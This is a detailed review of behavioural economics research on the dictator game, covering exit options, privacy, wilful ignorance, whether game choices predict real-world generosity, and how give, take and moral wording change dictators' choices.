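In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006), 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University divided $10 in steps of $1. After the dictators had chosen a split, but before the recipients had heard about the game, the researchers offered each dictator $9 in place of that split. If a dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Eleven accepted, including nine who had planned to give something.

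Leaving pays the dictator $9 and the recipient nothing. A selfish dictator would do better to play and keep all $10, and a generous one would do better to play, keep $9 and give $1. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain leaving, because keeping $10 is better for any β below 1 and giving $1 is better for any β above zero. Altruism and concern for the total can't explain it either.

In a second study, the researchers varied what the recipients would learn. Nine of 21 dictators left the ordinary game, but only one of 24 left a private version, in which any gift reached the recipient as an unexplained addition to the payment for another task. The dictators who left apparently wanted to avoid disappointing the recipient. If they had left because the option to leave seemed like a hint from the researchers, or to escape a difficult decision, dictators should have left the private game too.

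Dana and colleagues suggest a formula that includes this motive. If a dictator has E and gives x, her utility is:

U = E − x − a × |e − x|

Here e is the amount she thinks the recipient expects, and a measures how much she minds departing from it. Suppose that E is $10 and e is $5. If a is above 1, she would give $5 if she stayed, for a utility of 5, so she would much rather leave with $9. If a is between 0.2 and 1, she would keep everything if she stayed, but would feel bad enough about it to prefer leaving. If a is below 0.2, she prefers to stay and keep the $10. The formula can therefore explain why some dictators who planned to give nothing also paid to leave.

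The wish to meet the recipient's expectations doesn't explain why some people stayed. Anyone who gives more than $1 only for that reason should leave, yet 26 of the 43 dictators who had planned a gift in the two ordinary games went through with it. Some of the 26 may have planned to give only $1. In the private game, 13 of 24 gave something, although the recipients had no reason to expect anything.

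Capraro and colleagues cite another experiment, by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber (2012), in which dictators could opt out at no cost and receive the most that playing could have paid them. Some people who shared when they had to play opted out when they had the choice. If they cared only about outcomes, opting out would be the same as playing and keeping everything, so anyone who preferred to share should have played.

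Dana and colleagues compare leaving the game to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. Players can't leave an ordinary dictator game, so they may be more likely to share in it than in daily life, where they can often avoid being asked.

### Privacy from the experimenter

An anonymous dictator may still care what the experimenter thinks of her. In a double-blind game, neither the other participants nor the experimenter can tell who gave what. Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues used this procedure in experiments published in 1994 and 1996. According to Engelmann and Strobel, it cut giving by about half.

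In an experiment by Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002), dictators earned either $10 or $40 in a quiz and then played a double-blind game. Of those with $10, 92% gave nothing, as did 97% of those with $40. People also give less when they have earned the money, so we can't tell from this result alone how much privacy contributed.

Later estimates suggest that privacy matters much less. After adjusting for other features of the experiments, Grech and colleagues find that giving in double-blind games differs from giving in other games by less than half a percentage point. The Danish experiment was double-blind, because only the national statistics office could link participants' codes to their names. Even so, without a take option, 74% of dictators gave something and mean giving was 29%, close to the usual average.

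The early results may also have a simpler explanation, which Engelmann and Strobel suggest: elaborate secrecy can make dictators doubt that the recipient exists. A dictator who cares only about outcomes should then give less, because her gift might not help anyone. Less doubt could likewise explain why mean giving rose from 18% to 27% in an experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy when dictators learned the recipient's family name. A name makes it more believable that a real person will receive the money, though it may also make that person seem less of a stranger.

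In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) compared a double-blind game with one in which the recipients did not know they were in an experiment. Some dictators still gave, and as in the private game at Carnegie Mellon, they could not have been trying to impress the recipient.

### Choosing not to know

A dictator can also avoid learning what her choice does to the other person. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, used a dictator game with only two options and let some participants keep the link between choices and outcomes uncertain. Moradi and Nesterov (2017) describe one version in which the dictator saw her own payoff and could then reveal the recipient's at no cost. Participants made about half as many generous choices when they could remain ignorant.

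An example shows why this is puzzling. Suppose option A pays the dictator $6 and option B pays her $5. The recipient is equally likely to get $1 from A and $5 from B, or $5 from A and $1 from B. In the first case, the dictator has to choose between her own interest and the recipient's, but in the second, A is better for both.

An altruist who puts a weight w on the recipient's money would choose B in the first case if 5 + 5w is more than 6 + w, which means w is above 1/4. Her expected utility is 6 + 3w if she chooses A without looking, and 5.5 + 5w if she looks first and then chooses the better option. Looking is better whenever w is above 1/4, so everyone who would make the generous choice with full information should also want the information. Somebody who would choose B if she knew the payoffs, but prefers not to find out, must also care about something else, perhaps avoiding the feeling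 that she has knowingly harmed someone.

### Norms, appearances and guesses about the experimenter

List argues that people follow social norms, and that the available choices influence which norm they think applies. In the ordinary game, an experimenter gives the dictator money and asks whether she wants to share it, which suggests that she ought to. Giving nothing is also her most selfish option. If she can also take the other player's money, giving nothing is a moderate choice. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber later measured such norms by asking people how socially appropriate each choice was.

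Alternatively, dictators may want to appear unselfish, to others or to themselves. In the ordinary game they can do this by giving, but when taking is possible, they can do it without giving anything, by leaving the recipient's money alone. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that their results fit both this explanation and a norm that depends on the available choices.

The exit experiments help separate concern for self-image from concern about what the recipient thinks. A dictator knows that she has kept the money whether or not the recipient finds out. If self-image were the main reason for leaving, many people should have left the private game, but only one did. Self-image is a more natural explanation in the game with hidden payoffs, because there the dictator is hiding the information from herself.

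Participants may also be acting on a guess about what the experimenter wants, an influence researchers call experimenter demand. They may infer that they are supposed to share when asked how much to share, or to take money when given an unusual option to take it. Bardsley asks in his title whether giving in the dictator game is "altruism or artefact". Privacy doesn't rule out demand, since a participant may try to do what the experimenter seems to want even when nobody can identify her. The private game at Carnegie Mellon is better evidence that demand didn't cause the exits, because the researchers made the same offer in both versions and got very different responses. But demand could still explain some of the gifts in the private game, where the researchers also asked people to divide the money.

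Demand effects less easily explain why so many people refuse to take money. In List's $1 version, about 80% of dictators left the recipient's dollar alone, though they could have taken it without any risk of punishment. When dictators could take up to $5, at most half took the full amount. List describes this restraint as a moral cost. If each person's moral cost is the same however much she takes, it was below $1 for about 20% of the students and below $5 for nearly twice as many.

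An ordinary dictator game doesn't measure this restraint, because a person who would take $5 from a stranger and one who would take nothing can both give zero.

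## Whether choices in the games predict other behaviour

People who are generous in one game tend to be generous in others, but the connection with behaviour outside the games is much weaker. Researchers have tested this by having the same people play several games, such as the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, and by comparing people's choices in the games with behaviour such as donating to charity or returning a lost wallet.

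### The same people in different games

Capraro, Jordan and Rand had 308 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partial transfers, then a dictator game. In the dilemma, 52% transferred everything, 19% transferred half, 22% transferred nothing and about 6% chose another amount. When the multiplier on transfers was higher, more people transferred everything and fewer transferred nothing. In the dictator game, each person had 10 cents to divide with a new stranger, and did not yet know what their first partner had done.

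The correlation between the two transfers was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Nearly everyone who gave as a dictator had also cooperated, but many cooperators gave nothing as dictators. We would expect this if some people cooperate because they care about the total payoff or count on their partner to cooperate too.

Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 cooperate and give, 35 cooperate but don't give, and 25 do neither. We can then be sure that anyone who gave also cooperated, but the chance that someone who cooperated also gave is only 53%.

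The table shows roughly how much a correlation helps in predicting one person's behaviour. It assumes that both behaviours follow a bell curve, though choices in these games do not. The last column also assumes that the behaviour being predicted has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Someone who always guessed the mean would therefore typically be off by 25 points.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that someone above the median in one is above it in the other | Typical error |
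|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% | 24.9 points |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% | 24.5 points |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% | 22.9 points |
| 0.56 | 31% | 69% | 20.7 points |
| 0.65 | 42% | 73% | 19.0 points |

Even a correlation of 0.56 reduces the typical error in predicting one decision from the other by only about a sixth. The procedure may also have produced some of that correlation. The two decisions looked alike and came one after the other, so people may have repeated their first choice to be consistent.

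Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found correlations between the dictator game, a public goods game and the trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. They also found that differences between people lasted for months, and proposed that humans have a "cooperative phenotype", a general tendency to give something up to help others. Yamagishi and colleagues (2013) and *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) also reported correlations between such games, the latter with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) found no correlation between a public goods game and a modified dictator game, but they had far fewer participants.

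For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had volunteers at the London School of Economics play seven one-shot games, including the dictator, trust and public goods games. They report that 32 of 48 correlations between decisions were significant, but this counts each pair of decisions twice. Of the 24 different pairs, 16 were significantly correlated, 13 of them positively. Only three correlations were above 0.4.

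### Misdirected letters

People might be consistent across games only because the games resemble each other. Franzen and Pointner (2013), in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, therefore delivered a seemingly misdirected letter to former dictators. In it, a grandmother congratulated her grandchild Alexander on his school grades and enclosed a banknote worth as much as the dictator's endowment had been. The dictators could keep the money or send the letter back. The letter reached 27 students in Cologne four or five weeks after they had played, and 75 students in Bern two years after.

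Of the 74 people who had given something as dictators, 72% returned the letter, compared with 50% of the 28 who had given nothing. The margin of error on this 22-point difference is about 21 points either way, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. The correlation between giving something and returning the letter was 0.20.

People's choices as dictators would not have helped predict who would return the letter. Guessing that all the givers would return it and all the others would keep it would have been correct for 67 of the 102 people, the same number as guessing that everyone would return it.

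The money in the letter already belonged to somebody, so keeping it is closer to taking money than to refusing to give any in the game. Returning the letter also takes some effort. Because of these differences, it might have been unrealistic to expect a stronger correlation.

Earlier field studies had mixed results. Benz and Meier compared classroom donations by students in Zurich with what the same students gave when their university asked them to support a fund for students in need. Students gave more in the classroom, and the correlations between the two amounts ranged from 0.25 to 0.4. Franzen and Pointner point out that the two situations were so similar that students may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to be consistent.

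In a study of cooperation by Florian Englmaier and Georg Gebhardt, students in Munich had to register library books in groups of four, without knowing that anyone was observing them. Those who did more of the work also contributed more in a public goods game two weeks later, with a correlation of 0.4. But other researchers found no relationship between indigenous Bolivians' choices in games and how they shared food in daily life. Volunteer firefighters gave more in the dictator game than other firefighters, but their giving was unrelated to how many operations they took part in.

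### Several games and several good deeds

A study that compares one game with one field behaviour can find a correlation by chance, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find one. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez reduced this problem by testing many combinations of games and field behaviours. They paid their participants £30 in notes and small coins on the last day and let them leave one at a time. Outside, each person met a research assistant who made one of five requests: help with carrying two boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

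Only one of the 48 correlations between game decisions and field behaviours was significant at the 5% level, although chance alone should produce two or three. It linked the amount people sent in the trust game to donations to the children's charity. None of the correlations for dictator giving differed significantly from zero.

Each comparison on its own had little statistical power, because only 44 to 73 people faced any one request. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Responses to the request to carry boxes also varied little, since 88% of people agreed.

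The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), also pooled earlier research, in which 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour were significant and the average correlation was 0.14. If every true correlation in the London experiment had been 0.14, roughly eight of the 48 should have been significant. The tests overlap, so the number could easily be higher or lower, but finding only one suggests that the links were weaker than average in London or that selective publication has inflated the average.

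Choices in the games don't predict people's own accounts of their behaviour much better. The London participants rated how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. People who gave more as dictators had somewhat higher scores, as did those who returned more in one of the trust games or contributed more in the public goods game, but no correlation exceeded 0.2. *To know or not to know?* (Capraro and Kuilder, 2015) asked 213 online workers how much they try to find out about the consequences before deciding whether to help someone. Those who said they try to find out more gave less as dictators, but their answers explained only 3% of the variance in giving.

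It is also unclear which behaviours the games should predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods games. They found that 34 of the papers connected the games to settings outside the laboratory, including charity, tipping, taxation, health care and military action. With so many candidates, researchers can explain away a missing correlation by saying the game was never meant to capture that behaviour, or justify a correlation with an analogy they thought of afterwards. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla propose using their list to choose the comparisons in advance. They left out the prisoner's dilemma, for which there is less field evidence.

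### Making the game more like the situation

In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) changed the dictator game in steps until it resembled a request for a charitable donation. In the first version, dictators divided €5 with another participant. In the second, the recipient was a charity, and in the third, dictators also earned the money first by typing sequences of letters and symbols. In the fourth, they gave the money in person to an assistant with a collection bucket, and could keep all of it by walking past.

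A few days later, participants came back for unrelated tasks and received €15. As they left, another assistant asked them to donate to a similar charity. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked. About 100 people per version completed the first two sessions.

| Recipient and procedure | Mean giving | Gave nothing | Correlation with later donation | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
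|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 28% | 25% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity | 45% | 15% | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity, earned money | 27% | 47% | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Charity, earned money, in person | 25% | 40% | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Changing the recipient to a charity greatly increased giving but did not make the game better at predicting later donations outside it. People who later donated nothing had still given the charity an average of €1.96 in the game. The large improvement in prediction came when dictators had to earn the money. Meeting the collector raised the correlation slightly further, but that difference could be due to chance. Because the researchers always added the changes in the same order, earned money might matter less when the recipient is another participant.

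Mean giving was almost the same in the first and third versions, but the third predicted donations far better. The average amount given in a game therefore does not show how well the game predicts individual behaviour.

The correlation of 0.65 may be partly due to some participants remembering their first answer and repeating it. In the fourth version, an assistant with a bucket asked for money for a charity, and a few days later another assistant with a bucket did the same. People who had not played the game donated about as much as those who had, so playing did not noticeably change the average. But consistency could strengthen the correlation without changing the average, if people who had given before gave a little more and people who had refused gave a little less.

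None of the four versions clearly predicted interest in volunteering. Donations and interest in volunteering were also unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people. Weak correlations are therefore not limited to games, since one kind of good deed may not predict another either.

### Single choices are noisy

Someone may refuse a collector because she is late, or give everything in a game on a whim. Such accidents weaken correlations even if a stable tendency lies behind both behaviours. If the reliability of a measure is the correlation we would get by taking it twice, the standard formula is:

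observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the behaviour)

If the true correlation is 0.5, the game has a reliability of 0.5, and a single good deed has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation would be about 0.16, close to the average in the pooled studies. Averaging k observations raises a reliability of ρ to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With seven rounds of the game and 14 good deeds, the two reliabilities would rise to 0.88 and 0.78, and the observed correlation to 0.41.

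Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their good deeds for 14 days. Choices in the games correlated only weakly with single deeds, but substantially more strongly with many deeds combined. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, similarly compared choices in several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and two other games with people's reports of their donations, commuting and environmental behaviour.

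This helps anyone who wants to know how helpful people are in general, but it doesn't make a person's single choice in a one-shot game a better predictor of whether they will stop for a charity collector tomorrow.

### Players who do not know they are playing

In all these studies, people knew they were in an experiment. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) ran a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas with players who didn't know this. As the blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes it, a man who said he was late for a ride to the airport offered $20 in casino chips to someone waiting alone. Another member of the research team stood nearby, talking on the phone. In one version, the man added that the recipient could split the chips with "that guy".

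None of the 60 people in these two versions shared any chips, so probably fewer than 6% of people would give in that situation. In a third version, people at the same kind of bus stop agreed to take part in a study and divided $20 in chips between envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE". They also had fake chips to even out the envelopes, so the researcher could not tell how much they had given. According to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016), most people in this version shared something.

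Awareness of the experiment may not explain all of the difference between people who knew about the study and people who did not. Those who knew had an envelope for giving and instructions to divide the chips. Those who did not know had to approach a stranger and start a conversation, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out in *are all dictator game results artifacts*. The stranger also had no obvious claim to the money, whereas another participant in a laboratory has at least come to the same experiment.

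Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, found that people can be just as generous when they don't know they are in an experiment. Residents of Tilburg in the Netherlands found an envelope containing €10 in their mailbox, addressed to someone else. About half forwarded it, and so did about half of the students and other citizens who knew they were taking part in an experiment. The envelope named the person who should have the money, which may explain why so many people passed it on even though nobody in Las Vegas shared their chips.

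Both experiments compare different groups of people, so they cannot show whether a person who is generous in one setting is generous in another. The share of people who act generously can be similar in two settings even when individuals act differently in each. Among the students who received Franzen and Pointner's letter, 73% had given something as dictators and 66% returned the letter, but a third did only one of the two.

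### Predicting people and comparing conditions

A game that predicts individual behaviour poorly can still be a good way to compare two versions of an experiment. If every dictator gave 20% when the instructions used one word and 30% when they used another, the experiment would detect the effect of the word. But people who read the same word would all give the same amount, so their choices could not predict which of them would return a letter or carry a box.

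Noise also causes less trouble in such a comparison. If a researcher randomly assigns enough people to each wording, individual whims roughly cancel out when their choices are averaged. With 500 dictators in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. A true effect of 5 points would usually show up clearly, even if the dictators' choices predicted nothing else they did.

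An effect found in the game may not appear outside it. In *Easy come, easy go* (2013), people donated more from a windfall than from money they had earned, both in the laboratory and in the field, although the amounts differed between the two settings. The matching direction is encouraging for comparisons between conditions, but researchers would still have to test the effect of a word in the field separately.

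The Las Vegas result also matters when comparing wordings. If people give more when they know they are in an experiment, and the increase is the same under every wording, the difference between wordings doesn't change. But if a word like "give" also hints at what the experimenter wants, the word's measured effect includes people's response to that hint. Randomly assigning the wording can show that it changed what people did, but not whether it made them care more about the other person.

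## Wording experiments in the dictator game

Researchers have most often varied the wording of the dictator game by switching between a give frame and a take frame, which allow the same divisions of the money. Early studies had conflicting results on whether dictators leave recipients the same amount in both.

### Give and take frames

In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) cite two studies in which dictators were more generous in the take frame, one by Swope, Cadigan and colleagues (2008) and one by Krupka and Weber (2013). Krupka and Weber, who started from an equal split, linked the difference to people's sense of what is socially appropriate. Capraro and Vanzo also cite studies that found no difference, including those by Dreber and colleagues, Grossman and Eckel (2015), Halvorsen (2015) and Hauge and colleagues (2016).

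The result from Swope and colleagues is weak evidence. *Taking games* lists 31 participants for the experiment and classifies the difference as not significant. The experiment, published as *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, also varied how much money people started with and whether they could decide the final division, so it tested more than wording.

Some of the null results are just as weak. *Taking games* lists 96 participants for Hauge and colleagues and only 30 for Grossman and Eckel, who initially allocated $20 to either the dictator or a real charity. These counts may leave out the give frame, because the same list has 284 people for an experiment with 567 dictators. But even if Grossman and Eckel had 30 people in each frame, the margin of error would be about half a standard deviation, or roughly 15 percentage points of the endowment.

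Dreber and colleagues provide a more informative null result. In three large experiments, run in a laboratory and on Mechanical Turk, they found no sign that dictators responded to the wording. In an online experiment that varied both the name of the game and the labels of the actions, the labels had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.93). *Prosocial behavior and gender* uses 663 decisions from their third and largest experiment, even after excluding everyone who gave more than half. *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?* cites several other studies that found that dictators ignore the names of the game and its actions.

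Opposite responses can also cancel out in an average. Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha (2017) found no significant difference between the frames overall, but women left recipients clearly more in the take frame, while men left somewhat less, though not significantly so. *Taking games* lists 70 participants for this experiment, so the contrast between the sexes comes from a few dozen women and men. Kettner and Ceccato (2014) told players each other's sex and found no significant effect of the frame.

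### The pooled estimate

*Taking games* combines 54 comparisons of the give and take frames. Dictators gave recipients 27.5% of the endowment in the give frame and left them 35.5% in the take frame, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 230 dictators in each frame for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, which helps explain why so many studies found none. Statistical checks showed no sign of publication bias.

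The pooled analysis leaves out four of the listed studies, including two of the three that found significantly less generosity in the take frame. It also leaves out two that found more generosity, including the experiment by Capraro and Vanzo, so the exclusions do not all favour one side.

The average of 8 percentage points combines different situations. The gap between the frames was 0.34 standard deviations larger when the recipient was a charity and 0.57 larger when people had earned the money. The estimated gap was only 0.15 standard deviations, or about 5 points, for an ordinary recipient, unearned money and normal stakes. Detecting a gap that small would take about 700 dictators in each frame, so even the experiments by Dreber and colleagues could have missed it.

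A take frame changes both the verb and who holds the money first. To separate the two, we can look at the 10 comparisons that used neutral terms such as "transfer" in both frames. In *Taking games*, Flage finds that the gap between frames does not differ significantly between these comparisons and the others, and concludes that words like "take" do not cause the gap, but the estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion firmly. Neutral wording reduced the gap by an estimated 0.15 standard deviations, which is as large as the whole gap for an ordinary recipient in the same regression. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 0.48 to an increase of 0.18, so neutral wording might remove the gap or double it.

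People seem to dislike taking. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2018) let dictators choose between a giving game and a taking game with the same possible payoffs. A large majority chose the giving game, and dictators were willing to give up a substantial part of their endowment to avoid taking. A charity that switched to a take frame might therefore raise more from each participant but lose people who could opt out.

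Another explanation for the gap is loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A dictator who starts with the money may experience giving some away as a loss, whereas a dictator who leaves money with the recipient only gives up a gain.

Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, studied a related frame in which both people start with money. Each might have $10, for example, and the dictator then decides how to divide a total loss of $10 between them. The final amounts can be the same as in an ordinary $10 game, but they now result from losses. Cochard and Flage adapt Fehr and Schmidt's formula by multiplying the dictator's own losses by θ and her dislike of inequality by ρ. She then splits the loss evenly if

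β > θ / (2ρ)

instead of β > 1/2. With a β of 0.45, a θ of 1 and a ρ of 1.25, the threshold is 0.4, so she would keep everything when dividing a gain but share a loss evenly. If θ is larger than ρ, the threshold rises above 1/2 and she becomes less willing to share. Across the pooled experiments, dictators were slightly more generous with losses, so loss aversion did not outweigh concern for the other person.

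### Why the halfway option matters

In an ordinary take frame, a dictator who wants an even split still has to take half of the money, so the wording may make the fair choice sound bad as well as the selfish one.

*Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to score how positive the possible choices sounded in the instructions of published dictator games, including Kettner and Ceccato's. The table shows the scores for Kettner and Ceccato's instructions, giving a range where the score depended on the sex mentioned.

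| Outcome | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient gets nothing | 4.5 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Each gets half | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| The recipient gets everything | 5.25 to 5.5 | 5.5 |

The even split scores 1.5 points above the selfish choice in the give frame and 1 to 1.5 points above it in the take frame. By this measure, a dictator choosing between these two options has no extra reason to be generous in the take frame. But leaving the recipient everything scores at most 1 point above the selfish choice in the give frame and at least 3 points above it in the take frame. The take frame might therefore have a larger effect if dictators had to choose between leaving the recipient everything and leaving nothing.

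GPT-4's scores fit Kettner and Ceccato's null result, but the model may have been trained on text about published experiments. That would make its scores less independent of the results they are meant to explain.

### Six words for the same choice

Capraro and Vanzo removed the halfway option so that they could change the instructions by a single word. Each dictator, recruited on Mechanical Turk, decided whether she or another participant would get all of a 50-cent sum. One version called the options "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal from the other participant". The other versions used "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost", each with its negation.

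The researchers assigned the words at random and varied the order of the two options, but the order made no difference. Dictators had to identify which option paid them the most and which paid the other person the most. Removing repeat entries and everyone who answered incorrectly left 567 of the original 727 observations. Every dictator also received money as another dictator's recipient, but did not know this when choosing.

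Overall, 14.1% let the other person have the money. Outcome-based preferences can explain some of these choices, for instance if a person values a stranger's money more than her own, but they can't explain why the share ranged from 5.0% with "boost" to 29.5% with "steal". The other percentages in the table were calculated from the published regression coefficients. The last column shows how strongly other people favoured the generous act over the selfish one, compared with "boost".

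| Word | Act it names | Chose the generous act | Moral rating gap, relative to "boost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | Generous | 5.0% | 0 |
| Give | Generous | about 9% | +0.11 |
| Donate | Generous | about 12% | +0.16 |
| Demand | Selfish | about 15% | +0.28 |
| Take | Selfish | about 15% | +0.44 |
| Steal | Selfish | 29.5% | +0.77 |

Dictators were significantly more generous with "steal" than with any other word. They were significantly less generous with "boost" than with "demand" or "take". Generosity did not differ reliably among "give", "donate", "demand" and "take".

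Six words give 15 pairwise comparisons, so a few might look significant by chance. Under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by 15, "steal" differs clearly only from "boost" and "give". The difference between "steal" and "take" has a p-value of about 0.02, which is above the corrected threshold. However, Capraro and Vanzo had used this pair to explain their hypothesis, so it could arguably be judged on its own.

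The experiment found no reliable difference between "give" and "take", but with only about 95 people per word, it could have missed one. The odds of a generous choice (the share who made it divided by the share who did not) were 1.9 times as high with "take" as with "give", with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 4.6. By a standard conversion, this is about 0.35 standard deviations, which is larger than the pooled gap between take and give frames. Capraro and Vanzo group their result with the studies that found no effect, but it fits the pooled estimate at least as well.

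The instructions stated only that 50 cents were available, not who owned them. The word "steal" implies that the recipient did, since a person can steal only what belongs to somebody else. Dictators may have been responding to this implied ownership as well as to the word's moral tone.

The effect may not be the same size in ordinary dictator games. Someone who would normally split the money evenly has to choose an extreme here, and the wording may easily sway her. The researchers also removed people after they had read the instructions. If one word confused more people than another, the remaining groups could differ even though the original assignment was random. Capraro and Vanzo report only the total number removed, not the number for each wording.

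### Matching the choices with moral ratings

Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 other people to judge the options. For every word, the raters read the decision and rated both acts from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right" on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and subtracted the average rating of the selfish act from that of the generous one:

score = rating of the generous act − rating of the selfish act

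For example, if people rated "to steal" at −0.8 and "not to steal" at 0.8, the score would be 1.6. Using separate raters avoided the problem that dictators might adjust their moral judgements to justify what they had just done. Some of the wording the raters read was awkward ("Give from the other participant" and "Donate from the other participant"), which may have affected their answers.

In the preprint, a logit regression of the dictators' choices on these scores has a coefficient of 2.218. Because a logit coefficient is a change in log odds, a one-point increase in the score multiplies the odds of a generous choice by e^2.218, or about 9.2. The score rises by one point when the generous act moves up one step on the five-point scale and the selfish act moves down one step. Starting from the overall rate of 14.1%, this would raise generous choices to about 60%.

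No two words in the experiment differed by that much. The largest difference was 0.77 points, between "boost" and "steal". The regression predicts odds 5.5 times as high for that difference, but the actual odds were about 8 times as high.

The preprint has one table comparing choices between each pair of words and another relating those choices to the ratings. Capraro and Vanzo note that the significance levels in the two tables are exactly the same and treat this as evidence that the ratings predict behaviour in detail. But the levels had to match. Each word has a single score, so for any two words the slope is just

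slope = difference in log odds / difference in scores

and its standard error is divided by the same number. For "take" and "steal", the difference in log odds is 0.830, with a standard error of 0.352. Dividing both by the 0.33-point difference in scores gives a slope of about 2.5 and a standard error of about 1.07. The ratio of estimate to standard error, which determines significance, stays at 2.36. The same would happen with any set of scores, including random numbers, as long as the two words had different ones.

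The ratings put all six words in the same order as the dictators' choices, which a random ordering would do only once in 720 times. However, "demand" and "take" were so close that one or two different choices could have reversed their order.

The slopes are also fairly similar where the data allow a reasonable estimate. In the five comparisons that include "steal", they range from 1.8 to 2.7. Across all 15 pairs they range from 0.3 to 6.6, but many of these estimates are very imprecise. Capraro and Vanzo pooled the 15 slopes and found an average of 2.238, with no sign of real variation. This pooled result is less certain than it looks, because each word appears in five pairs and the same choices are counted several times. In the journal version, they omit the regression and the second table and say only that the two patterns look very similar.

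Moral judgement is therefore a plausible explanation, but there are only six words to test it with. The three that name the selfish act also have the three highest scores, so some other difference between naming a selfish act and naming a generous one could contribute to the pattern.

*Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2024) reports how positive or negative the words in this game seemed to 567 people, which is a slightly different question from whether the act seems right. "Donate" had the highest score, 0.355, and "steal" the lowest, −0.49. SentiWordNet, the word list that the researchers had used to choose the six words, rated both "give" and "take" at zero, while people rated them at 0.325 and −0.315. A researcher who relied on the list to find neutral labels might therefore have chosen two words that participants did not consider neutral.

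### No comparison with "transfer"

The six-word experiment shows that some words change choices in this game, but none of its dictators read "transfer". It therefore cannot show whether Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues' choice of "transfer" over "give" affected their results. "Transfer" could have produced a higher, lower or equal rate.

If 9% of people chose the generous act with "give" and 12% with "transfer", a direct test would need roughly 1,600 people per word for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ordinary dictator game, which allows partial gifts, would need a separate test because the wording may matter less there.

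### Added sentences and political words

An experimenter can also add a sentence without changing the labels. Capraro and Vanzo cite Pablo Brañas-Garza's *Promoting helping behavior with framing in dictator games* (2007) among the studies in which moral reminders made people more generous. In a related experiment, reanalysed in *Prosocial behavior and gender*, Brañas-Garza and colleagues told some dictators that the recipient "relies on you".

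The recipient depends on the dictator in every dictator game, so the sentence adds nothing to the rules. But it draws attention to that dependence and may hint that the experimenter hopes for a gift. In the related experiment, only 26 people read the sentence and 26 read neutral instructions. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a difference between groups of that size must reach about 14 points to be significant, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very strong effect.

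The same wording can also affect people differently. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) described the decision to some dictators in terms of taxes. *Investigating Dishonesty* explains that they wanted to remind participants of their identity as Democrats or Republicans and of the norms that go with it. The wording's effect on norms and choices depended on the dictator's politics. Averaging over both parties might therefore understate how much the wording affected each.

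### When recipients choose the words

In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2022) tested whether recipients profit from choosing the words a dictator reads. In the first of three preregistered studies, 332 recipients chose one of the six descriptions for a dictator, who would not know that the recipient had picked it. The researchers paid each recipient according to the decision of a randomly selected dictator from the 2019 experiment who had read the same word.

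"Steal" was by far the most profitable choice, worth about 15 cents on average compared with 2.5 cents for "boost". Recipients chose "steal" more often than the one time in six expected by chance. The reported test statistics imply that about 28% chose it, while about 10% chose "boost" and 10% "demand". Most recipients therefore passed up the most profitable word. They also avoided "demand", although dictators had been about as generous with it as with "take".

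In the second study, 162 recipients could choose only between "steal" and "boost", and then predicted the dictator's decision. Half of those who chose "steal" expected to receive the money, compared with a quarter of those who chose "boost". The actual rates in 2019 were 29.5% and 5%. Both groups were too optimistic by about 20 points, but the difference they expected between the two words, about 25 points, was almost exactly right.

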